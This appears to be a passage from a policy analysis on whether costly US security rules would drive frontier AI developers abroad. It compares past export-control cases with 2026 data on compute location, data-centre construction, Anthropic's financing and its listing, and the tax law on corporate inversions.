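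Companies objected to the uncertainty as well as the limits. Officials could refuse a licence for classified reasons, and companies could not appeal to an independent body. One company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, even though officials had said approval would be routine. The government replied that it approved nearly every application, but companies told the council that they didn't apply when officials had warned them to expect a refusal.

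American companies could legally get around the rules, for example by selling a product without encryption to a foreign partner, which added the encryption and resold it. In 1998 a subcommittee that advised the government on encryption exports reported that many American companies were making arrangements with foreign suppliers, despite the legal risks. German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli encryption companies had benefited.

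*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 at the end of 1997. At least 167 of them used methods stronger than the 56-bit standard. Three American companies, PGP, RSA and Sun, had bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, which let them ship products from countries with lighter controls. This was displacement, since the companies themselves stayed in the United States.

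Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is the clearest example of a foreign rival that gained from the rules. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the limit on this one feature seems to have cost American companies sales of much larger products.

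It is hard to tell how much of the foreign growth the rules caused. The internet was creating demand for encryption everywhere, and many countries already had the expertise. When the American government invited designs for a new encryption standard in 1997, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad, and it eventually chose a Belgian one. Hoffman and colleagues themselves denied that the United States was losing the technology.

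Their survey also counted products, not sales, and some of the products were poor. The National Research Council found a British one that accepted single-character keys. The 1997 count included 963 American products, more than all the foreign products combined. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey.

The council could only estimate that the market affected by the rules was worth between a few hundred million dollars a year, counting only products whose whole purpose was security, and tens of billions, counting everything that might include encryption. Limits on foreign access to AI models would raise the same problem. If a customer rejects an American office suite because of limits on its AI assistant, the lost sale could be counted as the value of the assistant or of the whole suite.

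In January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits. It kept a review of products before sale, reports after export, and control over sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The old rules had probably delayed the spread of encryption somewhat, which was their purpose. The FBI had told the council that the rules may well have slowed it even inside the United States.

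### Satellites

The satellite rule followed a failed launch in 1996, when a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and another American manufacturer, Hughes, then reviewed the Chinese investigation. The Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the true cause of the failure, and officials feared that the same knowledge would help China build better missiles. In March 1999 the United States returned commercial satellites to the State Department's munitions list, after about three years under the Commerce Department's lighter controls.

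Under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), American satellite manufacturers needed approval at almost every stage of dealing with a foreign customer. They needed it even to discuss a satellite with its insurers, most of whom were in London. According to the law firm Milbank, the rules also applied to any foreign product with a controlled American part. European manufacturers therefore had a reason to stop buying American parts.

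The *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), by the U.S. Departments of Defense and Commerce, drew on a survey of 202 American space companies and business units. They spent only about $49 million a year on export compliance, or roughly 0.1% of their space sales, and the State Department refused fewer than 1% of licence applications. Yet they blamed the rules for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, mainly because licences took so long. That is about 12 times what they spent on compliance over those four years, which fits Brundage's view that delay costs more than direct spending.

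American manufacturers' share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue also fell, from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). *The effects of export control on the space industry* (The Space Review, 2006) gives a fall from 83% to 50% for commercial satellites. Over roughly the same period, the French manufacturer Alcatel, which marketed an "ITAR-free" satellite without controlled American parts, increased its share from about 10% to over 20%. The satellite operators Arabsat and Telesat Canada, which had been buying from American companies, gave contracts to the European manufacturer Astrium because they were worried about delays or tired of the paperwork.

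Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, disputes that the rules caused the decline. By 2013 the American share had climbed to 69% under the same rules, higher than before 1999. The industry records revenue in the year a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when munitions controls also applied. The dot-com crash came soon after the 1999 change and bankrupted several American satellite companies.

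Exchange rates probably also contributed to American satellite manufacturers' loss of customers. The euro fell from about $1.18 in January 1999 to about $0.83 in October 2000, which cut the dollar cost of a satellite built in Europe for €100 million from $118 million to $83 million. By 2008 the euro had risen to about $1.60, which would have helped American manufacturers win customers back.

European governments also supported their own manufacturers, and the French state owned part of Alcatel. But some American companies claimed that the American rules had prompted part of this support, because the European Space Agency was paying for substitutes partly to avoid them.

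Hoffner accepts that the American share might have been higher without the rules. But rules that stayed the same can't by themselves explain both a fall in that share and its full recovery. The lost contracts are better evidence than the market shares because the buyers had a specific reason to avoid American suppliers, but there were only a few such contracts. Estimates of the total loss differ widely. The Space Review put it at $2.5–6 billion between 1999 and 2006, while an industry association claimed $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law*.

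State Department investigators discovered that Alcatel's most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite model had contained controlled American parts all along, because some American suppliers had neglected to get licences. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the whole ITAR-free line by 2013.

Very few American organisations moved abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 3,780 organisations in the space industry, 995 of which had used the export control system between 2009 and 2012. Only 19 had moved production or research facilities out of the country, though 128 said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors. Most of the 19 had set up a separate facility abroad. (Hoffner gives 23 instead of 19 for the same survey, apparently by including organisations that didn't use the system.)

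Technology sometimes moved abroad without the facilities. One very small company found selling abroad so difficult that it was licensing its technology to European and Japanese firms, which would build their own thrusters. Of the universities that used the export control system, 28% had changed their research spending because of the controls, compared with 9% of companies. Universities mostly encountered the rules when foreign students and professors wanted to work on controlled technology, so their experience is a better guide than the manufacturers' to how a limit on foreign staff might affect an AI laboratory.

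These are the organisations' own accounts. Most wanted lighter rules and so had a reason to exaggerate the harm, which makes the small number that reported moving more credible. But the survey could easily have missed a company that had left the United States altogether.

In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list. SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014) called the change fundamental, but Congress had insisted on keeping the ban on selling China satellites with any American content. Alcatel had designed its ITAR-free satellites largely so that customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets, an option American manufacturers still couldn't offer.

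### Pathogen research

In autumn 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Congress responded by tightening the rules on "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins listed as potential weapons. The USA PATRIOT Act barred certain people from possessing them, including most citizens of countries the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. A 2002 law required laboratories holding them to register, control access and submit their staff to government background checks.

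*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examines whether the two laws damaged the field. It compares published papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, both select agents, with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that isn't a select agent.

Researchers found that research on anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002. More scientists published papers, more newcomers entered the field, and more institutions worked together. American scientists also wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues. International collaboration on anthrax declined, but only in research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. This makes it less likely that the security rules caused the decline, because they most affected laboratories that kept the dangerous strains.

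Authors entered and left select agent research faster than before, a bad sign that did not appear in *Klebsiella* research. Select agent research also became much less efficient, with each paper costing roughly two to five times as much in American research funding.

Federal spending on biodefence rose steeply in the same years, which could have hidden the effect of the security rules on the number of papers. If funding quadruples while the cost of each paper doubles, the number of papers still doubles. But the extra money could also explain part of the higher cost, because some of it went into buildings and equipment, and new research groups take years to publish. So the two- to five-fold increase in cost per paper probably overstates the effect of the security rules.

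The higher turnover doesn't show that scientists emigrated, because someone who stopped publishing on anthrax may instead have retired or switched to research on a bacterium that involves less paperwork.

Even the low end of the estimate is a doubling of the cost per paper, which would halve the output of a laboratory with a fixed budget. Brundage's example of a security measure that an AI company couldn't tolerate was one that caused a slowdown of that size. American pathogen research survived it because the government was also paying for far more research.

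### Departures and foreign rivals

None of these rules drove many organisations out of the United States, partly because leaving was a poor way to escape them. Taking encryption code or a satellite design abroad was itself an export, so a company needed a licence to leave with its technology. The encryption rules could also apply to work that Americans did abroad. A large bank told the National Research Council that its software might come under American controls if an American worked on it in England. A foreign company that used no American technology or staff didn't have this problem.

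Foreign rivals grew in encryption and, for a time, in satellites, though US controls were not the only cause. The study of pathogen research wasn't designed to show whether foreign laboratories overtook American ones, and the expansion of American research gives little reason to think they did.

China provides stronger evidence that export controls can stimulate foreign innovation. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares these goods with others that narrowly escaped the rule. Affected Chinese companies imported less of the restricted goods, raised their research spending by 49% and increased their patenting by 41%. The comparison makes it much easier to attribute these changes to the rule than in the case of Brokat or Alcatel, though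 more patents don't prove that the companies caught up with American suppliers.

Frontier AI has something in common with all three cases:

| | Encryption | Satellites | Pathogen research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | A few good programmers | Test facilities costing tens of millions of dollars | A secure laboratory | Data centres costing tens of billions of dollars |
| Delivery abroad | Over the internet | By physical shipment | Mostly in journals | Over the internet |
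| Foreign substitutes | Hundreds of products | A few manufacturers, often using American parts | Work by foreign laboratories | A few developers, often using American-designed chips |
| Main source of money | Private customers | Governments and private customers | Governments | Private investors and customers |

Like encryption, AI reaches customers over the internet, so they can quickly switch to a foreign rival. But the National Research Council thought foreign encryption companies were especially likely to emerge because software needs little capital, and a single country with weak controls was enough to produce one. Training a frontier model takes far more capital, so limits on foreign access would mostly help existing developers. Smaller companies could still build products on models whose weights anyone can download, much as Brokat built banking software around encryption methods that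 were already public.

The satellite case better shows how dependent those foreign developers might remain on the United States. A developer abroad that trains its models on American-designed chips is in a similar position to a European manufacturer that uses American parts in its satellites. It can win customers from American companies, but the US government still has some control over its supplies.

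Strict security would probably put more pressure on an AI company than it put on pathogen researchers. The researchers depended on government grants, and the government increased those grants as it tightened the rules. Private investors would be less willing to pay twice as much for each result, especially if a foreign competitor didn't have to.

A loss of customers lasts longer when it is harder for them to come back. The council warned that once a company has built its operations around a piece of software, even a better product may not persuade it to switch. Satellite operators choose a manufacturer again for each satellite, which may be one reason American manufacturers recovered. Switching AI models is easy for someone who only asks them questions, but much harder for a company that has designed its software and staff training around one.

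## Where the computing power is and how hard it would be to replace

Unlike a company selling encryption, which could start with a few good programmers, a frontier AI developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips. It can leave the United States only if it finds or builds comparable data centres elsewhere. Recent estimates put between 72% and 78% of the world's AI compute in the United States, depending on what they include.

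### Shares by country

In June 2026 Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic research institute ifo, put the United States' share of the world's AI infrastructure at 75%, China's at 15% and Europe's at less than 5%, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). DW doesn't explain how he arrived at these figures. They closely match estimates for 2025 based on known clusters of AI chips, which leave out undisclosed clusters.

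Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has since traced the chips themselves. Its *Geopolitics of AI* describes an October 2026 estimate that combines customs records with data on chips that countries make for themselves. Customs records are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, one of the last steps in making them.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Europe |
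|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuest | Not stated | 75% | 15% | Under 5% |
| Epoch AI | Compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | – |

The American share of AI computing power seems to be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, gives a US share of 78% for compute added in the first half of 2026. The report wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, so this figure needs some caution.

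China's share of AI compute depends heavily on how it is measured. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, according to 何, but they are weaker on average. The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a forecasting project, puts China's share at about 11% measured by electricity capacity, but only about 5% measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Both figures come from records of who owns chips, so they aren't directly comparable with the customs data.

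Smuggling makes China's share of global compute more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. An error of that size could change China's share by several percentage points, but the United States would still be far ahead.

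### Who owns the chips and who makes them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of it is outside the United States. Customers can also rent it remotely, so a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out.

Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. If Anthropic wanted to leave, it couldn't take most of its computers with it, because they belong to companies like Amazon. It would have to persuade its suppliers to serve it from another country or find new ones. Renting makes moving easier in one way, because the company has no buildings to sell, although it may still owe money on long contracts. But, as Woodruff pointed out, Washington could still put pressure on the company if it kept renting from American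 cloud companies.

Almost all AI compute depends on one chip manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and American companies design most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. A developer that moved to Europe would therefore still depend on American-designed chips and American export law.

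### Could a developer rebuild in Europe?

In March 2026 Leicht compared Anthropic's planned American capacity with what European governments could offer. Amazon was bringing about a million of its Trainium2 chips online for Anthropic at a 2.2-gigawatt campus. Anthropic also had capacity coming from Google and from a separate $50 billion data centre deal. The public supercomputers in EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, had about 57,000 AI chips in total, roughly a seventeenth of the number planned for the Amazon campus.

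The ratio is rough because the chips differ in power, and it leaves out Europe's private data centres, though including them doesn't change the conclusion much. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to have less computing power than the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's AI data centres will have about 2 gigawatts of power by the end of 2026. Even if Anthropic could take over all of them from their existing users, it would have slightly less power than at that one campus.

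The EU hopes to close some of the gap with "AI gigafactories", large computing clusters built with public support. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. It then delayed its formal call for proposals, and a year later nobody had started construction. Leicht expected the first gigafactories to open no earlier than 2028. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. A single one-gigawatt data centre costs about that much at the low end of estimates.

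Private projects look more promising. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 gigawatts of AI compute in Europe by 2031, including gigawatt-scale sites in France and Portugal, if companies build most of what they have announced. That would be plenty for a developer of Anthropic's present size. But in the same forecast the United States has a little under 70% of about 370 gigawatts, or roughly 250, and a developer trying to keep up with American rivals would need far more in 2031 than it needs now.

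### Power, construction and chips

Getting electricity usually takes longer than putting up the building. A utility has to check whether the grid can carry the extra load, and a large site often needs new power lines and transformers. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America on average, and sometimes five. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a data centre takes to start operating after it has its main permits and a plan for power, and collected reported waiting times for grid connections:

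| | Approval to first operation | Wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | – |
| United States | 24 months | 1–3 years |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 months | – |
| Germany | 42 months | Up to 7 years |

The first column excludes the time needed to find a site and get permission to build. A large site needs about another year to reach full capacity. The estimates are for a typical 100-megawatt project in a favourable part of each country, so individual sites can differ a lot. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

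Data centres can open a year or more sooner if they generate their own electricity, usually with gas turbines, instead of waiting for a grid connection. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for example, installed about 460 megawatts of turbines at its site in Tennessee. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American building times would be closer to Germany's if developers couldn't do this. Foreign governments could allow turbines too, but large ones now take two to three years or more to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028.

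A company that rebuilt abroad would also need chips, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that demand still exceeds supply. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026, and Europe 2031 puts current growth at about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the world would add about 36 gigawatts in a year, and replacing a 2.2-gigawatt campus would take about 6% of that. A rich developer might be able to buy that many chips, but it would need them in addition to those it was already buying to grow.

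Woodruff and Leicht seem right that no frontier developer could move its existing operation abroad quickly. Even with money, permits and chips, a developer would probably wait two to four years for replacement data centres abroad, and it would need its American ones in the meantime.

### Training can go farther away than serving users

Developers can train AI models in remote places with spare power, because training doesn't need to be near customers. Serving users works better when the chips are fairly close to them, because distance delays the answer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say this delay rarely matters for AI today, but they expect it to matter more for uses such as self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. Privacy laws can also require companies to process some data in the customer's own country.

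As far as customers are concerned, training is easier to move than serving users. But the largest training runs need an enormous amount of power at one site or a few closely linked ones, and few foreign grids will be able to supply that much soon. A company can serve its users from many smaller data centres, though.

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to serve foreign users from data centres abroad, so a new data centre for European customers is weak evidence that American rules drove AI development out of the country. A new foreign training site would be stronger evidence, because customers don't benefit from having training done nearby. A rule on weight security could still apply to either kind of site, because a company has to put a copy of the weights wherever it runs the model.

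### Sites in the Gulf and elsewhere

Developers that don't insist on moving everything at once have plenty of foreign projects to choose from. Europe 2031 lists announced sites of a gigawatt or more in six countries outside the United States, China and Europe. The sites total 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 5 in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. Together that is nearly 24 gigawatts, more than ten times the capacity of the Indiana campus, although announced sites are often never built.

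The US government supports some of this building. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, although he has also threatened a tax on foreign sites. The American projects in the Gulf therefore show that companies will put valuable chips abroad when the terms are good, but not that they would do so against the government's wishes.

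A country that wants to lure AI developers away from the United States would do better to offer electricity quickly than cheaply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that electricity usually costs an American AI data centre less than 10% of its yearly revenue, which helps explain why even doubling the price would hurt the operator less than a year's delay would. Location also makes little difference to the price of chips and other computing equipment, which make up about 80% of the cost of building a data centre.

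The UAE offers both, and before the war with Iran its sites were worth about 3.5% more than American ones in the same model. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. By one estimate, war insurance in the Gulf rose to $5 million for $100 million of cover, 19 times the previous price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated that a short war would leave a site in the UAE worth 1.7% less than an American one, and a long war 7.8% less.

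*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) describes several security risks besides drone attacks. Spies might steal model weights or sabotage a training run. The host government might use its own laws to demand data or change how a site operates. It could also threaten to cut off access during a diplomatic dispute, once American companies had spent too much on the site to leave. These risks differ greatly between countries, and Brookings recommends deciding which kinds of work can safely go where instead of ruling out foreign sites.

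Leakage would therefore be much lower if a strict American rule pushed training to a well-protected site in Canada than if it pushed the same work to a Gulf site exposed to foreign spies. In peacetime, a developer that cared only about speed might well prefer the Gulf site.

American opposition to data centres could push more of them abroad. Lawmakers in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones, some counties already have temporary bans, and some members of Congress want a national one. People object to higher electricity prices, water use and the prospect of AI taking their jobs. So far developers have usually been able to build in a friendlier state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the broadest bans are unlikely to pass but that opposition is growing rapidly. A security rule that added a year to construction would do more damage if the friendly states were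 already turning developers away.

IFP has warned that if American electricity supply continues to grow too slowly, companies will need to build most new AI data centres abroad. It suggests that the government might then reserve scarce American power for training and let companies serve users from other countries. So far, though, customs data show that the United States is still getting most of the world's new chips. But chips arriving in 2026 mostly go to sites planned years earlier, so the data would be slow to show that developers had started choosing other countries.

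### New chips and old ones

The best argument that AI compute is more mobile than it looks is that most of it will soon be new. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a more recent figure of 2.6 times. If that rate continued for two years, today's chips would make up only about 15% of the total, even if none of them wore out. Li also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, nearly twice as fast as compute, so old chips may lose importance even faster for serving users.

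As in any fast-growing industry, displacement alone could therefore shift much of a developer's compute abroad without moving any existing chips, but the developer would first have to wait for the foreign sites. Suppose its compute doubles every year, and it decides today that every new site will be in Canada. Sites already under construction at home supply all its growth for the first two years, so its American compute grows from 1 unit to 4. In the third year it adds 4 more units, all in Canada, so half of its compute is abroad three years after the decision.

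This seems a much more realistic way to leave than dismantling data centres, and officials could easily miss it during the first two years. But the developer would still be exposed to American pressure, because it would depend on its American sites until the Canadian ones opened and on American-designed chips afterwards.

The argument will also weaken if growth slows. Europe 2031 projects that bottlenecks in chipmaking will slow growth in AI compute to about 1.25 times a year by 2031. At that rate, new sites would take about three years to make up half of the total, on top of the time needed to build the first ones. Moving abroad by building new sites would therefore probably take a company longer in the 2030s than it would now.

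### How Bitcoin miners left China

Bitcoin mining offers a test of how fast owners can move computing hardware when they have to. Miners use specialised chips to compete at solving puzzles, and the winners receive new bitcoins. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown, and over the next few weeks provincial authorities ordered mines to close.

The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the computing power used for mining fell from 46% in April to zero in July. It estimated that the American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4% over the four months to the end of August, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%.

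These figures make the move look bigger than it was. If every Chinese machine had vanished and nothing had changed elsewhere, the American share would still have risen to about 31%, because the total would have been smaller:

16.8 / (100 − 46) ≈ 0.31

Total computing power is a better guide. It fell by 38% in June and then rose by 20% over July and August, which left it about a quarter below its level before the ban. Only about a third of the loss had been made up by the end of August, and some of that came from new equipment rather than machines from China. The total didn't recover fully until about December.

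Some miners probably never left China. In September 2021 the country reappeared in the Cambridge data with about 22% of the world's mining. The researchers located miners by their internet addresses and suspected that many in China had been disguising theirs. Part of the apparent growth in other countries may therefore have been miners who were still in China.

Bitcoin machines are also much easier to move than an AI data centre. Each one works on its own and needs only a slow internet connection, so a miner can put a few hundred in a shipping container next to a power station. If the power fails, the machines stop and start again later. Frontier training needs many thousands of chips working together through very fast connections, and the newest chips need liquid cooling. Smugglers have shown that the chips themselves can be moved, but a developer can't train a frontier model on them without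 a suitable building and enough power.

Miners who moved could also spread across many small sites. All the mining in China probably used around 5 gigawatts, only a little over twice the planned capacity of Amazon's Indiana campus. Even so, the miners who moved to Kazakhstan strained its grid, and in January 2022 the country temporarily cut off their electricity.

The Chinese Bitcoin miners had little choice but to leave, because the government had banned their business and wasn't trying to keep their machines in the country. A costly security rule would leave an AI developer free to stay, and the developer would lose far more than the miners did by going offline. When the Chinese machines stopped, Bitcoin automatically made its puzzles easier, so the network kept working and the remaining miners earned more. If a frontier developer lost most of its chips for six months, its rivals would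 use that time to train better models and take its customers.

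## Investors, stock markets and the legal home of a company

A developer that found enough data centres abroad would still have to pay for them. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute under long contracts and need money from investors as well as customers to pay for it. Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, show in unusual detail how it pays for its compute.

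### How Anthropic pays for its compute

By 10 November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on compute, under contracts that run as late as 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). It owes $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, so its payments rise to an average of about $117 billion a year between those dates.

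Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, slightly less than next year's commitments alone. Revenue is growing very fast, so it may well catch up. But many customers can leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the compute (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

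Anthropic owes its three main cloud suppliers at least $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google is due the most, at $121.3 billion, followed by Amazon at $110.0 billion and Microsoft at $44.9 billion. These companies have data centres in many countries, so the contracts don't necessarily keep Anthropic in the United States. But if it moved to a supplier abroad, it would pay twice for much of its compute. Even if it could cancel or resell nine-tenths of the minimum, the rest would cost $27.6 billion, nearly three times the moving cost in the earlier break-even example. However, Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so it might no longer owe them the money if the government stopped them from serving it.

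Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon put $8.0 billion into notes that convert into Anthropic shares, and it offers a credit facility that Anthropic can draw on as Amazon delivers compute (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Fortune (2026) reported estimates in June that Amazon's stake was worth $135–160 billion. Google and Microsoft have also invested heavily, and all three companies are also Anthropic's customers and competitors (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If Anthropic left the country and fell behind, Amazon would lose money as both a shareholder and a supplier of compute.

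Debt can tie a developer to particular buildings. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion deal in which a separate company would borrow money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. In June it wasn't clear whether the deal had closed. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would depend on leasing the chips to somebody else or selling them, so they would probably resist moving the chips to a country where that was harder.

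Anthropic has started leasing its own data centres to depend less on the cloud companies. Partners find the land and power and run the sites, and Anthropic pays $125.2 billion in rent over five years. It still depends on American backers, though. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

### The listings of 2026

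In March, Leicht argued that Anthropic wouldn't leave, partly because moving would delay its stock market listing. Anthropic wanted to sell shares to the public before OpenAI did, while investors were keen to own an AI company. If it moved, he thought, it would have to win those investors over again and list on a weaker exchange, and OpenAI would list first.

Anthropic did list first, on the Nasdaq exchange in New York on 19 November, after raising $81.3 billion in the largest public offering in history. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had set the previous record of $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic was also raising $26 billion privately from buyers that included Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin,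 2026). Together the two sales would cover about 18 months of its commitments at next year's rate.

On 8 June, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing (ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026)). By September it had put the listing off until 2027, and Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026)). Leicht's point about timing therefore still applies to OpenAI, but no longer to Anthropic, which has already raised its money.

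A listed company has a different reason to stay, because its share price would react at once to any plan to leave. Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion when trading opened. If news of a move cut its value by 5%, shareholders would lose $100 billion, ten times the moving cost in the break-even example.

American investors could also lose interest. In October the research firm New Constructs said Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. A developer with huge bills and a collapsing share price might accept a bailout from a foreign government, even if it had to build its next data centres in that country.

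### Could investors elsewhere pay?

The available figures for 2025 measure different things but give a sense of scale. The US and Chinese figures come from Stanford HAI's 2026 index, the European figure from the data firm Crunchbase, and the Gulf figure from the consultancy Global SWF.

| | Investment in 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | Private investment in AI |
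| China | $12.4 billion | Private investment in AI, leaving out large state funds |
| Europe | About $58 billion | Venture capital for companies of every kind |
| Gulf | About $23 billion | AI and digital investments by three state funds, at home and abroad |

Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round in May 2026, according to Particle News. That is more than venture investors put into all European startups in 2025. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, one of the largest AI investments in Europe up to then. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML provided €1.3 billion of it.

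Companies have also raised much less on stock markets outside the United States. The record on those markets is the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in Riyadh in 2019. Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised about $1.2 billion between them.

Foreign investors already fund some frontier AI development. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX also took part. SoftBank, a Japanese company, supplied $30 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised early that year without listing on a stock exchange.

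Leicht suggests that allied countries use their sovereign wealth and pension funds to attract developers. These funds have enough money in principle. Norway's is worth about $2 trillion, and Anthropic's commitments for the next year equal roughly 3.5% of that. But Norway's fund invests mostly in listed shares and can't own more than 10% of a company's voting stock. It would also be reckless for any fund that invests people's pensions to put so much into one loss-making company every year.

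Abu Dhabi is probably the most plausible alternative source of funding, since its funds are accustomed to making large, risky investments in technology and it can also offer sites and electricity. Even there, the data centres would need American-designed chips. A developer that wanted to leave the United States could probably find foreign investors for part of its budget, but replacing all its American money within a year or two looks close to impossible.

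### What a new legal domicile changes

A company registered abroad can still raise money in the United States. Alibaba, whose parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, raised $25 billion in New York in 2014. A frontier developer could therefore try to move only its legal domicile and keep its American investors and data centres.

American tax law makes this difficult for a large company. The usual method is an inversion, in which an American company merges with a smaller foreign one under a new foreign parent. Since 2004 the result has depended mainly on how much of the new parent the American company's old shareholders own:

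- At 80% or more, the United States goes on taxing the parent as an American company.
- Between 60% and 80%, it treats the parent as foreign but limits some of the tax savings for ten years.
- Below 60%, these rules don't apply.

If the American company is worth *A* and the foreign one *F*, and the merger is paid for entirely in shares, the old shareholders own:

*A* / (*A* + *F*)

To get this below 80%, *F* must be more than a quarter of *A*. A $2 trillion developer would need a foreign partner worth over $500 billion, and very few exist. If it merged with Mistral at Mistral's September 2025 valuation of €11.7 billion, the developer's shareholders would own more than 99% of the new parent, so the parent would still be treated as American for tax purposes.

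An exception applies to a group that already has at least 25% of its staff, payroll, assets and income in the new country. No frontier developer based in the United States is likely to qualify soon. But a developer that spent several years building most of its new data centres and hiring most of its new staff in Canada might, so gradually building up operations abroad could make it much easier to move a company's legal home later.

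The company's American shareholders may also owe tax on their gains as if they had sold their shares. Early employees whose shares are worth hundreds of times what they paid could owe a large bill and have no cash to pay it. Shareholders in a small start-up have little gain to tax, and a company founded abroad avoids the problem.

The government can tighten the rules while a deal is pending. In April 2016, two days after the Treasury announced new restrictions, the drug company Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger that would have moved its legal home to Ireland.

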